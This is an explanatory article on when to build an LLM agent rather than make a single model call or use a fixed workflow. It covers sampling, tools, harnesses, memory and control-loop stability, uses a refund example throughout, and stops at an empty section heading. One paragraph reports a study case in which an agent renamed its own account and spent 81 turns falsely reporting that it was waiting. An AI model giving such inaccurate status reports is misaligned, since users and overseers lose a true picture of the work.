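# LLM agents as control loops: when to use one instead of a single model call, and why heavily agentic designs are hard to audit

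## Model calls, tools, memory and fixed workflows

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it. It cannot look up an order, send an email or change a file by itself. An LLM agent puts the model in a loop with tools. Ordinary software prompts the model for the next action, carries it out, adds the result to the text and repeats these steps until the model gives a final answer or the loop reaches a limit. Companies use agents to write code, handle customer support and do research on the web.

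A developer can build an agent around a language model, call the model once and use its output, or write a program that calls it several times in a fixed order. These designs have much the same parts but differ in how many decisions the developer leaves to the model. A small example can show how the parts work, in which a customer tells an online shop that an order arrived broken and asks for a refund.

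### Model calls

A model call is one request to a language model, which takes in a text and returns another. The input text, called the context, holds everything the model can read at that moment. For the refund request, it might contain the shop's instructions, its refund policy and the customer's message. Software splits the context into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model then scores how well each token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, would fit next. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end of the context and repeats the process for the next token.

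The formula for the probabilities is the softmax. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting the developer controls. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a refund request with a toy vocabulary of four tokens, each standing for an action. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking the customer to clarify 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At *T* = 1 the exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which add up to 19.125, so looking up the order gets 12.182 / 19.125, or 0.637. Other temperatures spread the same four scores differently:

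| Action | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Software that always takes the top token (greedy decoding) would look up the order every time. Software that samples uses a pseudo-random number to choose a token, and each token's chance of being chosen equals its probability. At *T* = 1, about one customer in five would get an escalation and one in fifty a refusal, even if they all sent the same message to the same model. The scores are invented, but a real model does the same arithmetic over a far larger vocabulary.

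Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, because most software then decodes greedily, but some remains. Computers round their numbers, so the last digits of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, which in turn depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server is processing together. When the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities, these rounding differences can change which one is chosen. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an explanation by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which attributes most of the remaining variation to batch sizes changing with server load, neither of which the user controls.

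Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batch size changes a model's output. They ran a small open model on the same text alone and then in a batch of 32, and its top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. Running it alone twice changed nothing. At all 62 positions, the two best scores were within 0.05 of each other. Earlier work that they cite found rates of 0.3 to 1.3% on larger models. Even rare changes can matter because every token becomes part of the context for the tokens after it. When they had small models write full answers to school maths problems, using a lower-precision number format for the computation, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes before they applied their remedy. Server operators can remove the effect, but the model then runs about half as fast.

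A model call also leaves the model's weights, the numbers set during training, unchanged. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, so a program that holds a conversation has to send the whole conversation again with every request. In the guide's example, the opening greeting uses 12 input tokens and the follow-up question uses 30, because the second request includes the greeting and the reply to it. The developer can even write the model's earlier replies by hand, and the model has no memory to check them against. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation for a short while so that the program sends only what is new, but the model still works only from the context supplied for each call.

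### Tool calls and the harness

A model that only returns text can describe a refund but cannot make one. For that it needs a tool, which Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools*, describe as a name, a plain-language description of when to use it and a schema (a formal list of the arguments it takes and what it returns). The software around the model, the harness, puts these descriptions into the context. A lookup of the broken order then goes like this:

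1. The harness sends the model the customer's message along with the description of a tool named `look_up_order`, which takes an order number.
2. The model writes a structured request in place of a reply: `{"name": "look_up_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "4417"}}`.
3. The harness parses this text and runs an ordinary database query.
4. The harness adds the result to the context as more text, say `{"item": "lamp", "price": 38, "delivered": "2026-11-27"}`, and calls the model a second time.
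5. The model either answers the customer or writes another tool call.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* sets out the same five steps. A single tool call therefore requires at least two model calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model sees the tool's schema and result, but not its code. A tool call is in effect a proposal, which the harness can log, alter or reject.

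A proposed tool call can match its schema and still be wrong. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls conform to the schema, but a correctly formatted order number may belong to someone else's order. In its guide, OpenAI advises developers not to ask the model for values the program already has. If the customer has picked the order from a menu, the refund tool should have no order number field for the model to fill in, and code should supply the number. Tool descriptions also take up context, and OpenAI suggests, as a soft rule, offering the model fewer than twenty tools at the start of a turn.

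A line of code that looks like a single model call may contain a small loop of them, because some tools run on the model provider's servers. Anthropic, for example, runs web searches and code on its own servers, and one request can trigger several rounds of searching and reading before a response comes back. The response lists what ran, and a cap on the number of rounds can interrupt the work partway.

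"Harness" is a recent term in this sense, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that it has no single definition; some authors use "scaffold" for the prompt and tool list that a developer prepares in advance, and "harness" for the software that then runs them. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word back through software test harnesses to horse tack. De Macedo's strict definition requires a loop, tools, active management of the context and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions, which excludes any system with a fixed sequence of steps. If "harness" simply means the software that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls, stores state and enforces limits, a fixed sequence has one too. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, cites work in which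 changing the harness improved an agent's performance while the model stayed the same.

Tool use of this kind goes back to 2022, when Yao and colleagues proposed ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. As Abuzakuk and colleagues describe it, the model alternates between writing out its reasoning and calling a tool, and each result comes back as an observation for the next round of reasoning. Early systems described the tools in the prompt and extracted the model's requests from its text. In 2023, OpenAI built function calling into its interface, with models trained to write calls in a set format. Anthropic moved its Claude 3 models to a native format in 2024, and its *Legacy tool use* still documents the prompt-based method that this replaced. Every new data source still needed its own connector, so in November 2024 Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered an open standard,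 MCP, to replace these connectors. Rijo's *Explaining MCP* (2026) describes it as a documented way for an application to find out which operations a remote system offers, invoke one and get a structured answer. By July 2026, McCaffrey's *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026) was calling it the standard method for connecting agents to tools. McCaffrey was writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, which has an interest in making that claim, but rival companies do build on MCP. Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* describes the company's push for that month's revision, which made every request independent of earlier ones. Native tool calls and MCP are now the usual ways to connect a model to other software, but neither determines when to use a tool. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that protocols standardise the format of a call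 but leave open when, and under what policy, a model should make one.

### Memory

The model keeps nothing between calls, so anything that looks like memory is text the harness sends it. The customer's message and the order record, for example, stay in the context as long as the harness keeps sending them. Contexts have a size limit, so in a long run the harness eventually has to drop older material or replace it with a summary (compaction).

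The other place is a store outside the context. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists the usual forms as plain text files, searchable structured notes and small databases. A note in such a store has no effect until it is loaded into the context. Code can fetch it before the call, or the model can make a tool call to fetch it. Anthropic publishes a memory tool for this, and the developer's program does the reading and writing. Suppose the shop's store holds a note that the same customer got a refund for a broken lamp in March. If the harness loads the note, the reply may take account of the refund. Otherwise, the call proceeds without that information.

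Hydari and Iqbal draw a related distinction between a system's state and the model's context. The order database, the clock and the queue of waiting cases are all part of the refund system's state, but the model's context contains only what the harness writes into it. This is another reason the same request can lead to different outputs. A customer may send identical words on Monday and Tuesday, but if a database row or stored note in the context has changed in between, the model reads different text.

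### The refund request without an agent

The simplest design uses one model call. The shop's program puts the refund policy, the customer's message and an instruction to draft a reply into the context, and a staff member reads the draft before sending it. This may be all the shop needs for setting the tone and explaining the policy. But the context doesn't include the order record, so the model can't check whether the order exists, what it cost or when it arrived. Any promise in the draft to refund £38 would be a guess stated as fact. The staff member still has to check the order and make the refund.

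A fixed workflow brings in the missing facts. The developer writes the order of the steps into code before any customer arrives:

1. A model call reads the message and returns one label from a short list: damaged item, late delivery, product question or other.
2. If the label is "damaged item", code takes the order number from the support form and fetches the order from the database.
3. Code applies the refund rule. The shop might refund a broken item automatically if the customer reports it within 30 days of delivery, it cost less than £100 and the order has had no earlier refund. Anything else goes to a member of staff.
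4. A second model call receives the message, the order record and the decision, and drafts the reply.

This workflow has two model calls and no tool calls, because code does the lookup every time without a request from the model. The model reads the customer's message and writes the reply, while a rule that anyone at the shop can inspect makes the decision about the money. Given the same label and order record, the rule always returns the same answer. Variation can still enter at the first step, where a wrong label sends the customer down the wrong branch, and at the last, where the reply may misstate the decision. The shop could catch some misstated decisions with a few lines of code that check the draft for the right amount.

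However, a fixed workflow is rigid. Another customer might write that one lamp arrived broken, that a second never came, and that they would prefer a replacement to a refund. The first call has to choose one label for the whole message. If it picks "damaged item", the workflow will refund one lamp without addressing the missing lamp or the request for a replacement.

### Five workflow patterns

Most fixed workflows combine a few standard arrangements. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 post by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, named five of them, and the names are still in use.

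In prompt chaining, each model call works on the output of the previous call, and code can check the result between calls. Anthropic gives the example of a program that has a model write an outline, checks that the outline meets set criteria, and only then has the model write the document.

In routing, a model or an older kind of classifier first classifies the input, and code then sends it to the branch for its class. The refund workflow starts this way, and its later steps form a short chain. Developers also route by difficulty, sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model.

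In a parallel workflow, a program runs several model calls at once and combines the results. The calls may do different jobs. For example, one might answer a customer while another screens the customer's message for abuse. The calls may also all do the same job, such as checking a piece of code for security holes, with the program counting their answers as votes.

In the orchestrator-workers pattern, one model call breaks the task into subtasks, other calls carry them out, and the orchestrator merges the results. Anthropic recommends it for jobs like changing a large program, where nobody can predict how many files will need editing.

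In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one model call produces a draft and another criticises it, in a loop. Willison singles out Anthropic's sample code for this pattern, in which one call writes a program and a second reviews it until the review finds no more problems.

These five patterns differ a lot in how much they leave to the model. In chaining and parallel calls, code determines every step and the model supplies only the content. In routing, the model makes one choice, among branches the developer wrote. In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, the evaluator's verdict determines the number of rounds, unless code caps it. The orchestrator decides the most, since it chooses the subtasks themselves. Anthropic still counts this pattern as a workflow, which fits a little awkwardly with its own definition of workflows as systems that run through "predefined code paths", because it writes in the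 same post that the subtasks "aren't pre-defined". Code still fixes the order of planning, doing the work and merging the results. If the third worker finds something that makes the plan pointless, a workflow in this basic form has no step for making a new one.

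## What makes a system an agent

An agent can change its plan after every result. The developer writes the instructions and tools but doesn't set the order of the steps in advance, and usually specifies only a maximum number of steps.

### The loop

Suppose a run has reached step *t*. Its history, *h*ₜ, contains the instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request, and every action and result so far. One turn of the loop goes like this:

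1. The harness builds a context *c*(*h*ₜ) from the history, and the model chooses an action: *a*ₜ ~ π(· | *c*(*h*ₜ)).
2. If *a*ₜ is a reply to the user, the run ends.
3. Otherwise *a*ₜ is a tool call. The harness executes it and gets back an observation, *o*ₜ₊₁.
4. The harness extends the history to *h*ₜ₊₁ = (*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁) and starts the next turn, unless the run has reached its step limit.

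The policy π gives every possible action a probability in a given context, and ~ means that the software draws an action with those probabilities. In a language model, the softmax gives the probability of each token, and the probability of a whole tool call is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) describes almost the same loop for a model that answers questions using Wikipedia. The model can search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer, so it decides when to stop. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (Lu, Ding et al., 2026) gives a newer version, in which one action can contain several tool calls and a step limit can also end the run. It treats the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions in which the agent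 receives observations of the world but never sees its full state. That fits the refund system, whose database the model sees only through tool results.

In code, the loop takes about ten lines:

```
history = [instructions, tool_descriptions, request]
for step in range(10):
    context = build_context(history)
    action = call_model(context)
    if action.is_reply:
        return action.text
    if allowed(action): observation = run_tool(action)
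    else: observation = "Not permitted"
    history = history + [action, observation]
return hand_to_staff(history)
```

Only the fourth line calls the model, but the model's output determines which tool runs and whether the loop ends. Replacing that line with one that reads the next action from a prewritten list would make the program a fixed workflow.

Commercial agents use the same loop with a lot of added engineering. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex repeats the loop until the model writes a message with no tool call, which may be an answer or a question for the user. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the conversation grows past a set number of tokens, Codex compacts it, and the model then chooses its actions from the shorter text. This is why the formula uses *c*(*h*ₜ) instead of *h*ₜ.

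### The refund request as an agent run

Suppose the shop gives an agent four tools and its refund policy, and a customer writes that order 4417 arrived broken and asks for the money back. A run might go like this:

| Step | Action the model chooses | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `look_up_order(4417)` | Lamp, £38, delivered 27 November |
| 2 | `issue_refund(4417)` | Refused: this order already has a refund |
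| 3 | `list_payments(4417)` | £38 refund sent 1 December; returned by the bank 3 December, card closed |
| 4 | `send_payout_form(4417)` | Form emailed to the customer |
| 5 | Reply explaining the returned payment and the form | None; the run ends |

The refusal at step 2 is unexpected because neither the customer's message nor the order record mentioned an earlier refund. If the refund had gone through, the model would probably have confirmed it and stopped. Instead it checks the payments, and what it finds there changes its next step again. In another run, the model might have responded to the same refusal by telling the customer that the shop had already refunded the order, which would match the shop's first record but leave the customer without the money.

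The fixed workflow described earlier sends any order with an earlier refund to a member of staff, who would probably find the returned payment too. This is slower but safe. A developer who knew that banks sometimes return refunds could also write a branch for this case. The agent's advantage here is that it can handle a case nobody wrote a branch for. It still relies on code for the most important safeguard, since the refund tool checks for earlier refunds before it pays anyone.

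The run also ends before the customer has the money, because the loop stops when the model writes a reply, whether or not the task is complete. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the end of a run from the completion of a task. It defines a task by an outcome that must hold at the end, conditions that must hold along the way, the actions the agent may take, and a budget. For the shop, the outcome might be that the customer has received £38 exactly once. The task would then still be open at step 5, and would stay open if the customer never filled in the form.

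### Agents as control loops

In engineering, a control loop is a system that acts, measures the effect and acts again. It has a goal, a controller that decides what to do, a system under control, and a sensor that measures that system. In a heated room, the thermostat compares the thermometer's reading with the temperature set on the dial and switches the heater on or off. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early example, a water clock that Ktesibios of Alexandria built around 250 BCE, with a regulator that kept the flow of water constant.

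The parts correspond fairly well to those of an agent:

| Part | Heated room | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 °C on the dial | Instructions, policy and the customer's request |
| Controller | Thermostat switch | Language model, with the harness around it |
| Controlled system | Heater and room | Order database, payment system, customer's case |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Tool results |

A heater on a timer is an open loop. It runs for two hours every morning, even if someone has left a window open or the day is already warm. A thermostat closes the loop because its next action depends on a measurement. A program that asks a model for a complete plan and then carries out every step regardless of the results also runs an open loop. In the refund run, the plan would have been to look up the order, refund it and confirm the refund. The program would have sent the confirmation even after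 the refund tool had rejected the request.

Yao and colleagues tested how closing the loop affects a model's answers. They had PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, answer questions either by reasoning alone or by alternating reasoning with Wikipedia searches. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to check, searching raised accuracy from 56.3% to 60.9%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, searching lowered the score slightly, from 29.4% to 27.4%.

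To find out why, they read 200 of the HotpotQA runs, half of them with correct answers. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned and none when it could search. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of the searching model's failures, against 16% for the reasoning-only model, and the searching model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of its failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. The best method on HotpotQA let the model search first, then took a vote among 21 reasoning-only answers if it hadn't finished within seven steps. The model is four years old and its scores are weak evidence about current models, but the trade-off is easy to recognise. An observation can correct a model's false belief only if it contains relevant information and the model uses it.

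A closed loop alone doesn't make a system an agent, because a fixed workflow can also respond to measurements, for example by repeating a database query that failed. A thermostat only responds to measurements, and its designer decided in advance what it would do at every temperature.

It is also debatable which part of an agent is the controller. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) assign that role to the harness and describe the model on its own as open-loop, because it receives only the input the harness gives it. They cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, on which six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other in one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it was moved from that harness to Claude Code. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model, so this may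 be an unusually good match, but the harness clearly has a large effect on performance.

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that a better model makes errors rarer but does not improve the response to them. The refund run suggests otherwise, because the same harness would pass the refusal at step 2 to any model, and the model determines whether the next action is to check the payments or to send the customer away. It seems more accurate to treat the two together as the controller. The harness limits what the model can see and do, and the model chooses among the remaining actions.

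### Where the comparison breaks down

A thermostat can calculate its exact error by subtracting the temperature reading from the target. The refund agent's goal is a few paragraphs of policy and a customer's complaint. There is no formula for comparing "refund sent, returned by the bank" with "treat customers fairly", so the model has to judge how far along the case is. Some tasks allow a more objective measurement. A coding agent, for example, can run a program's automated tests and count the failures, which doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Anthropic calls it crucial for agents to get this kind of "ground truth" from their environment at each step.

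The model may not act on the measurement even when it is available. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, nearly all from systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. They used a language model to annotate the runs, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

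They also describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Two observations had shown evidence of the mistake. According to the diagram, this was a closed loop because observations kept coming back, but the agent did not correct its mistake.

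A thermostat also responds the same way to the same reading, while an agent's controller is usually random. If the shop reran the refund request from step 3 with an identical history, the model might list the payments one time and hand the case to staff the next. Engineers analyse systems with random disturbances, but they usually have a description of the noise, such as its average size, and in an agent the noise is in the choice of action.

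An LLM agent's output becomes part of its later input. A simple thermostat's past decisions affect it only through the room's temperature. Some engineered controllers keep a memory, such as a running total of past errors, but use it in a fixed formula. A language model reads its old messages and tool calls as text, including any mistakes, and continues from there.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether earlier mistakes in a model's context do harm. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They edited the earlier answers in the context to control how many were wrong. At turn 100, the models were less accurate than at the start even if every earlier answer was right, and accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models were no less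 affected by the mistakes. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were not affected. Most leading models now work this way, so the effect may matter less than it did, at least on tasks this simple. The result also counts against Zhang and colleagues' claim that only the harness determines how an agent copes with errors, because both kinds of model had the earlier mistakes in their context and only the kind of model differed.

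### What control theory can prove

For a thermostat or an aircraft's autopilot, engineers can often prove stability, meaning roughly that the system returns to its target after a disturbance and stays close to it. The usual method is to find a quantity *V* that measures the distance from the target and to show that it keeps shrinking. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar definition for agents. If *V*(*s*ₜ) is the distance between the agent's state and the nearest state that satisfies the goal, a run is stable when

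E[*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) | *s*ₜ] ≤ *V*(*s*ₜ) for every *t*,

so that on average no step takes the agent further from the goal. This is a definition and they do not prove that any agent meets it. It also needs a distance, and it isn't obvious what that would be for a refund. The refused payment at step 2 looks like a setback, but it led to the discovery that the first refund had bounced.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, do prove a stability theorem, for an AI agent that supervises a physical control loop such as a vehicle's. They distinguish five levels of agency by what the agent can change while the system is running. At the lowest level everything is fixed. Each higher level adds a power: adjusting the controller's settings, switching between controllers or tools, rearranging how the components connect, and finally changing the goal. Each power can disturb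 the system, and so can delay while the agent reasons or waits for a tool. Their condition for stability is, in simplified notation,

γ − (*a* + *d* + *l*) > ln ν₁ / τ₁ + ln ν₂ / τ₂

Here γ is the rate at which the system settles if the agent leaves it alone. The terms *a*, *d* and *l* are the losses from adjusting settings, from changing goals or designs, and from delay. Each switch between controllers can multiply *V* by up to ν₁, and these switches are at least τ₁ apart on average; ν₂ and τ₂ are the corresponding quantities for rearrangements. If the inequality and the theorem's other assumptions hold, the system converges exponentially to its target.

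As an invented example, suppose γ is 1 per second, each controller switch at most doubles *V*, and the agent does nothing else. Then τ₁ has to exceed ln 2, or about 0.7 seconds. If adjustments reduce the margin by 0.3 and delay reduces it by 0.2, only 0.5 is left, and the agent has to wait about 1.4 seconds between switches. All the agent's powers reduce the same margin, so an agent that is stable with any one of them may be unstable with all of them. Eslami and Yu simulated a small system with two controllers, each stable by itself. By the theory, switches had to be about 1.30 seconds apart, and the simulated system became unstable when they were less than about 1.2 seconds apart.

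The simulation did not include a language model. The theorem assumes known bounds on how strongly the agent's decisions disturb the system, and Eslami and Yu write that checking such bounds may be hard for language models. They also set ambiguity in language to zero. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of work on physical and networked systems, identifies the same gap as the field's main open problem. It reports that nobody has a bound on a model's error from which a stability proof could start, so designers use the model as a slow supervisor and leave stability and safety to a conventional controller underneath. The refund tool that checks for earlier payments is a modest software version of this arrangement.

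Attempts to prove that a loop of pure text settles down have had little success. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) studied a loop in which a writer drafts an answer and a critic asks for revisions. An earlier version of the project claimed that each round was a contraction, a mapping that brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor, so that repeating it always leads to a single end point. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has shown that language models have this property. The remaining proof shows only that the loop stops within a maximum number of rounds, which follows from a counter in the code.

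In measurements on 60 questions, the drafts changed less from round to round on average, but the change shrank at every round in only about 5% of the runs. Six rounds gave no detectable gain in quality over a single draft, which used 86% fewer tokens. The same small model wrote, critiqued and judged the drafts, so a stronger critic might have done better.

The instructions also affect how a loop behaves. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which a model repeatedly transformed its own output. With one prompt the texts converged on a small region of meaning, and with another their meaning kept shifting. A developer can therefore influence and measure which of the two happens, but cannot yet guarantee it.

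### Competing definitions

People argued about the word "agent" long before language models. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) quotes a 1994 complaint that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed the people who built them. Willison collected 211 definitions on Twitter, and a language model sorted them into 13 groups.

In the broadest definition in common use, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. That covers people, robots, thermostats and every design in the refund example, including the single model call, if reading a message counts as perceiving and writing a draft counts as acting. The definition is useful for a general theory of rational behaviour, but it doesn't help in deciding how to build a refund system.

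Anthropic's definition is narrower. In an agent, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", while in a workflow they follow paths set in code. Willison settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He included the goal because it implies a stopping condition, but decided against specifying that a user sets it, since one agent can set goals for another. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ on a system in which code makes a model write a search query, runs the search, repeats this exactly three times and then asks for an answer. This system fits Willison's sentence because it runs tools in a loop towards a goal, but it is a workflow by Anthropic's definition because code directs the process. Willison explains, however, that the model requests the actions, which suggests that he has the same thing in mind as Anthropic. *Workflow vs. Agent*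 explicitly distinguishes workflows from agents by whether a script or the model directs the run, not by whether there is a loop.

OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites this and Anthropic's wording as evidence that even leading companies emphasise different properties. OpenAI's definition describes what the user gets, so a fixed workflow that settles refunds overnight would satisfy it. Lassiter and Bent instead treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, pursuit of goals, and consistency over time. These dimensions help in choosing what to test, but a system can score high on one and low on another, so the scores don't settle whether to call it an agent.

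Mitchell and colleagues also use degrees, but tie each one to a line of code. At the lowest level, the program only prints or processes the model's output. At the second, a router, the output selects one of two branches. At the third, the model chooses a tool and its arguments. At the fourth, which they call a multi-step agent, the model controls whether the loop continues and what happens next. At the top level, the system writes and runs new code. This level fits awkwardly with the rest because it concerns what the system can do more than who decides when to do it. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, often inside a sandbox that limits the files and networks they can reach.

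Other scales measure independence from people. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the lowest level is an assistant that offers help on demand while the user stays in charge. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise defines autonomy as how far an agent acts without human intervention. Autonomy in this sense differs from how much the developer leaves to the model, though the two are easy to confuse. If a member of staff had to approve every tool call in the refund run, the agent would have very little autonomy, yet the model would still propose each step. The fixed refund workflow can pay customers all night with no human involved, but it never chooses its own next step. Eslami and Yu make the same distinction for machines. They call a controller that follows one fixed law without supervision autonomous, but say it has no agency.

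### Five hard cases

The definitions are easiest to compare on systems near the boundary:

| System | Anthropic | Willison | Mitchell and colleagues | Who chooses the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chain that uses tools | Workflow | Not an agent | Simple processor | Code |
| Long reasoning answer, no tools | Single model call | Not an agent | Simple processor | There is only one step |
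| One request, many searches on the provider's server | Agent | Agent | Multi-step agent | The model |
| Evaluator loop run by code | Workflow | Not an agent, if it has no tools | Arguably a multi-step agent | Code, except for when to stop |
| Router | Workflow | Not an agent | Router | The model, once |

The fixed chain shows that tools alone don't make an agent, because code decides when each tool runs.

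A long reasoning answer is harder to classify, but it is an open loop with respect to the world. A reasoning model may try an approach, reject it and start again over thousands of tokens, much as an agent would. Yao and colleagues treat each thought as an action that changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation, so the context grows only by the model's own text: *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The model can notice a contradiction in its reasoning, but if it starts from a wrong delivery date, further thought will not give it the right one. Adding a single search tool can turn the same model into an agent.

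When searches run on the provider's servers, a single request can contain the whole loop. The system is an agent if the model decides within that request whether to search again, because the classification depends on how the whole system chooses its steps. This is true even if the request is only one step in somebody else's fixed workflow.

Definitions differ on whether the evaluator loop is an agent. Anthropic calls it a workflow because code alternates between the writer and the critic. But if the critic's approval ends the loop, a model controls whether the program continues, which is how Mitchell and colleagues identify a multi-step agent. The model may never use that control. In Shrivastava's test, one version of the loop could stop early only if the critic approved the draft, and it ran to the six-round limit on every question. A critic that only reads the draft adds another model output,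 whereas one that runs the code under review adds a measurement from outside the model.

The router has the least control that still counts as control. The model chooses a branch once and makes no further choices, even if a later step in that branch produces an unexpected result.

### Who chooses the next step

For someone designing or checking a system, the most useful test is whether code or the model chooses the next step when more than one is possible. The system is a fixed workflow if code always chooses, and an agent if the model keeps choosing, based on the results so far, until the task ends. Many systems lie in between, and saying which decisions the model makes is more informative than arguing about the label. In the refund workflow, the model chooses once, among four labels. In the agent run, it chooses five times in a row, each time among four tools and a reply, and also fills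 in the arguments. The developer still decides which tools exist, which requests each one rejects and how long the run can last.

Some choices matter far more than others, so a simple count of them can be misleading. A model that picks the order of ten web searches makes more choices than one that decides once whether to pay £5,000, but most people would want to watch the payment more closely.

A design is over-agentic when it leaves decisions to the model that code could have fixed in advance with no worse result. The definition applies to individual decisions, so a system can be over-agentic in one place and not in another. The code must do at least as well as the model on both common and unusual requests, because a fixed rule that matches the model on simple refunds may fail when one lamp is broken and another is missing.

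*Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026) offers a possible example from a simulation of loneliness in a population. In one version, a language model set the parameters of a support policy directly. In another, explicit formulas set them and changed each by at most 0.05 per update. Loneliness ended up 11.7% lower with the formulas. When the model set the parameters, they swung back and forth, and the outcome was slightly worse than with a policy that never changed (0.687 against 0.674, where lower is better). The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model had no cap on the size of its changes, and a cap might have removed some of the swings. Still, formulas are well suited to numerical adjustments with known inputs, as in this case.

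The refund agent is over-agentic at step 1. Every refund request needs the order record, and the order number is in the customer's message or on the support form, so code could fetch the record before the first model call. The step would be over-agentic even if the model had never skipped the lookup.

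## When a loop is worth its cost

An agent is worth its extra cost when it handles unexpected cases, such as the refund that the bank returned. The choice of design therefore depends on how often such cases occur and how much it matters to handle them well.

### Six conditions

Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or code their sequence in advance. One example is fixing a bug in an unfamiliar program, where the fault could be in any file and what you find in one file affects where you look next. Translating a product description and then checking its length doesn't need an agent, because the two steps are the same for every product. A varying number of steps doesn't justify an agent by itself. A program that summarises every page of a document might make 3 model calls for one document and 300 for another, but an ordinary `for` loop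 can handle both.

For a loop to be useful, the task must also require information that the model doesn't have at the start. Often the only way to learn why a program crashes is to run it and read the error message. A model asked to summarize a contract already has the text, so it would only reread it in any further steps.

The agent should be able to check its results against something outside the model. For example, it can run the tests after changing a program, but there is no such test for a memo on next year's strategy. A second model call can criticise the memo, but Shrivastava's writer-and-critic loop showed no detectable improvement after six rounds of criticism.

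An agent's mistakes should do little harm or be easy to undo. A developer can throw away a copy of the code that an agent has edited, but nobody can take back an email to 10,000 customers. Whether an agent meets this condition can depend on its tools. An agent that writes to customers would meet it if it could only save emails as drafts.

The task has to be worth the money and the wait. An agent that spends an hour and a few pounds finding a fault is well worth running if an engineer would take a day to find it. Sorting an email by topic may be worth only a penny, so a long run would cost more than the result is worth. A loop can also be too slow even when it is affordable. Twenty calls of five seconds each take 100 seconds, which is far too long for a fraud check while a customer waits at the checkout.

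Finally, a loop is suitable only if nobody has to state in advance what the system will do. A manager who wants a list of possible suppliers probably doesn't care which websites the agent reads first, but a bank that turns down loans may have to show that it ran the same checks on every applicant. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a guide for companies, recommends fixed workflows for compliance checks because of their "clear audit trails and deterministic behavior". "Deterministic" is slightly too strong because the model's outputs within a workflow still vary, but the order of the steps is fixed.

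### What the tokens cost

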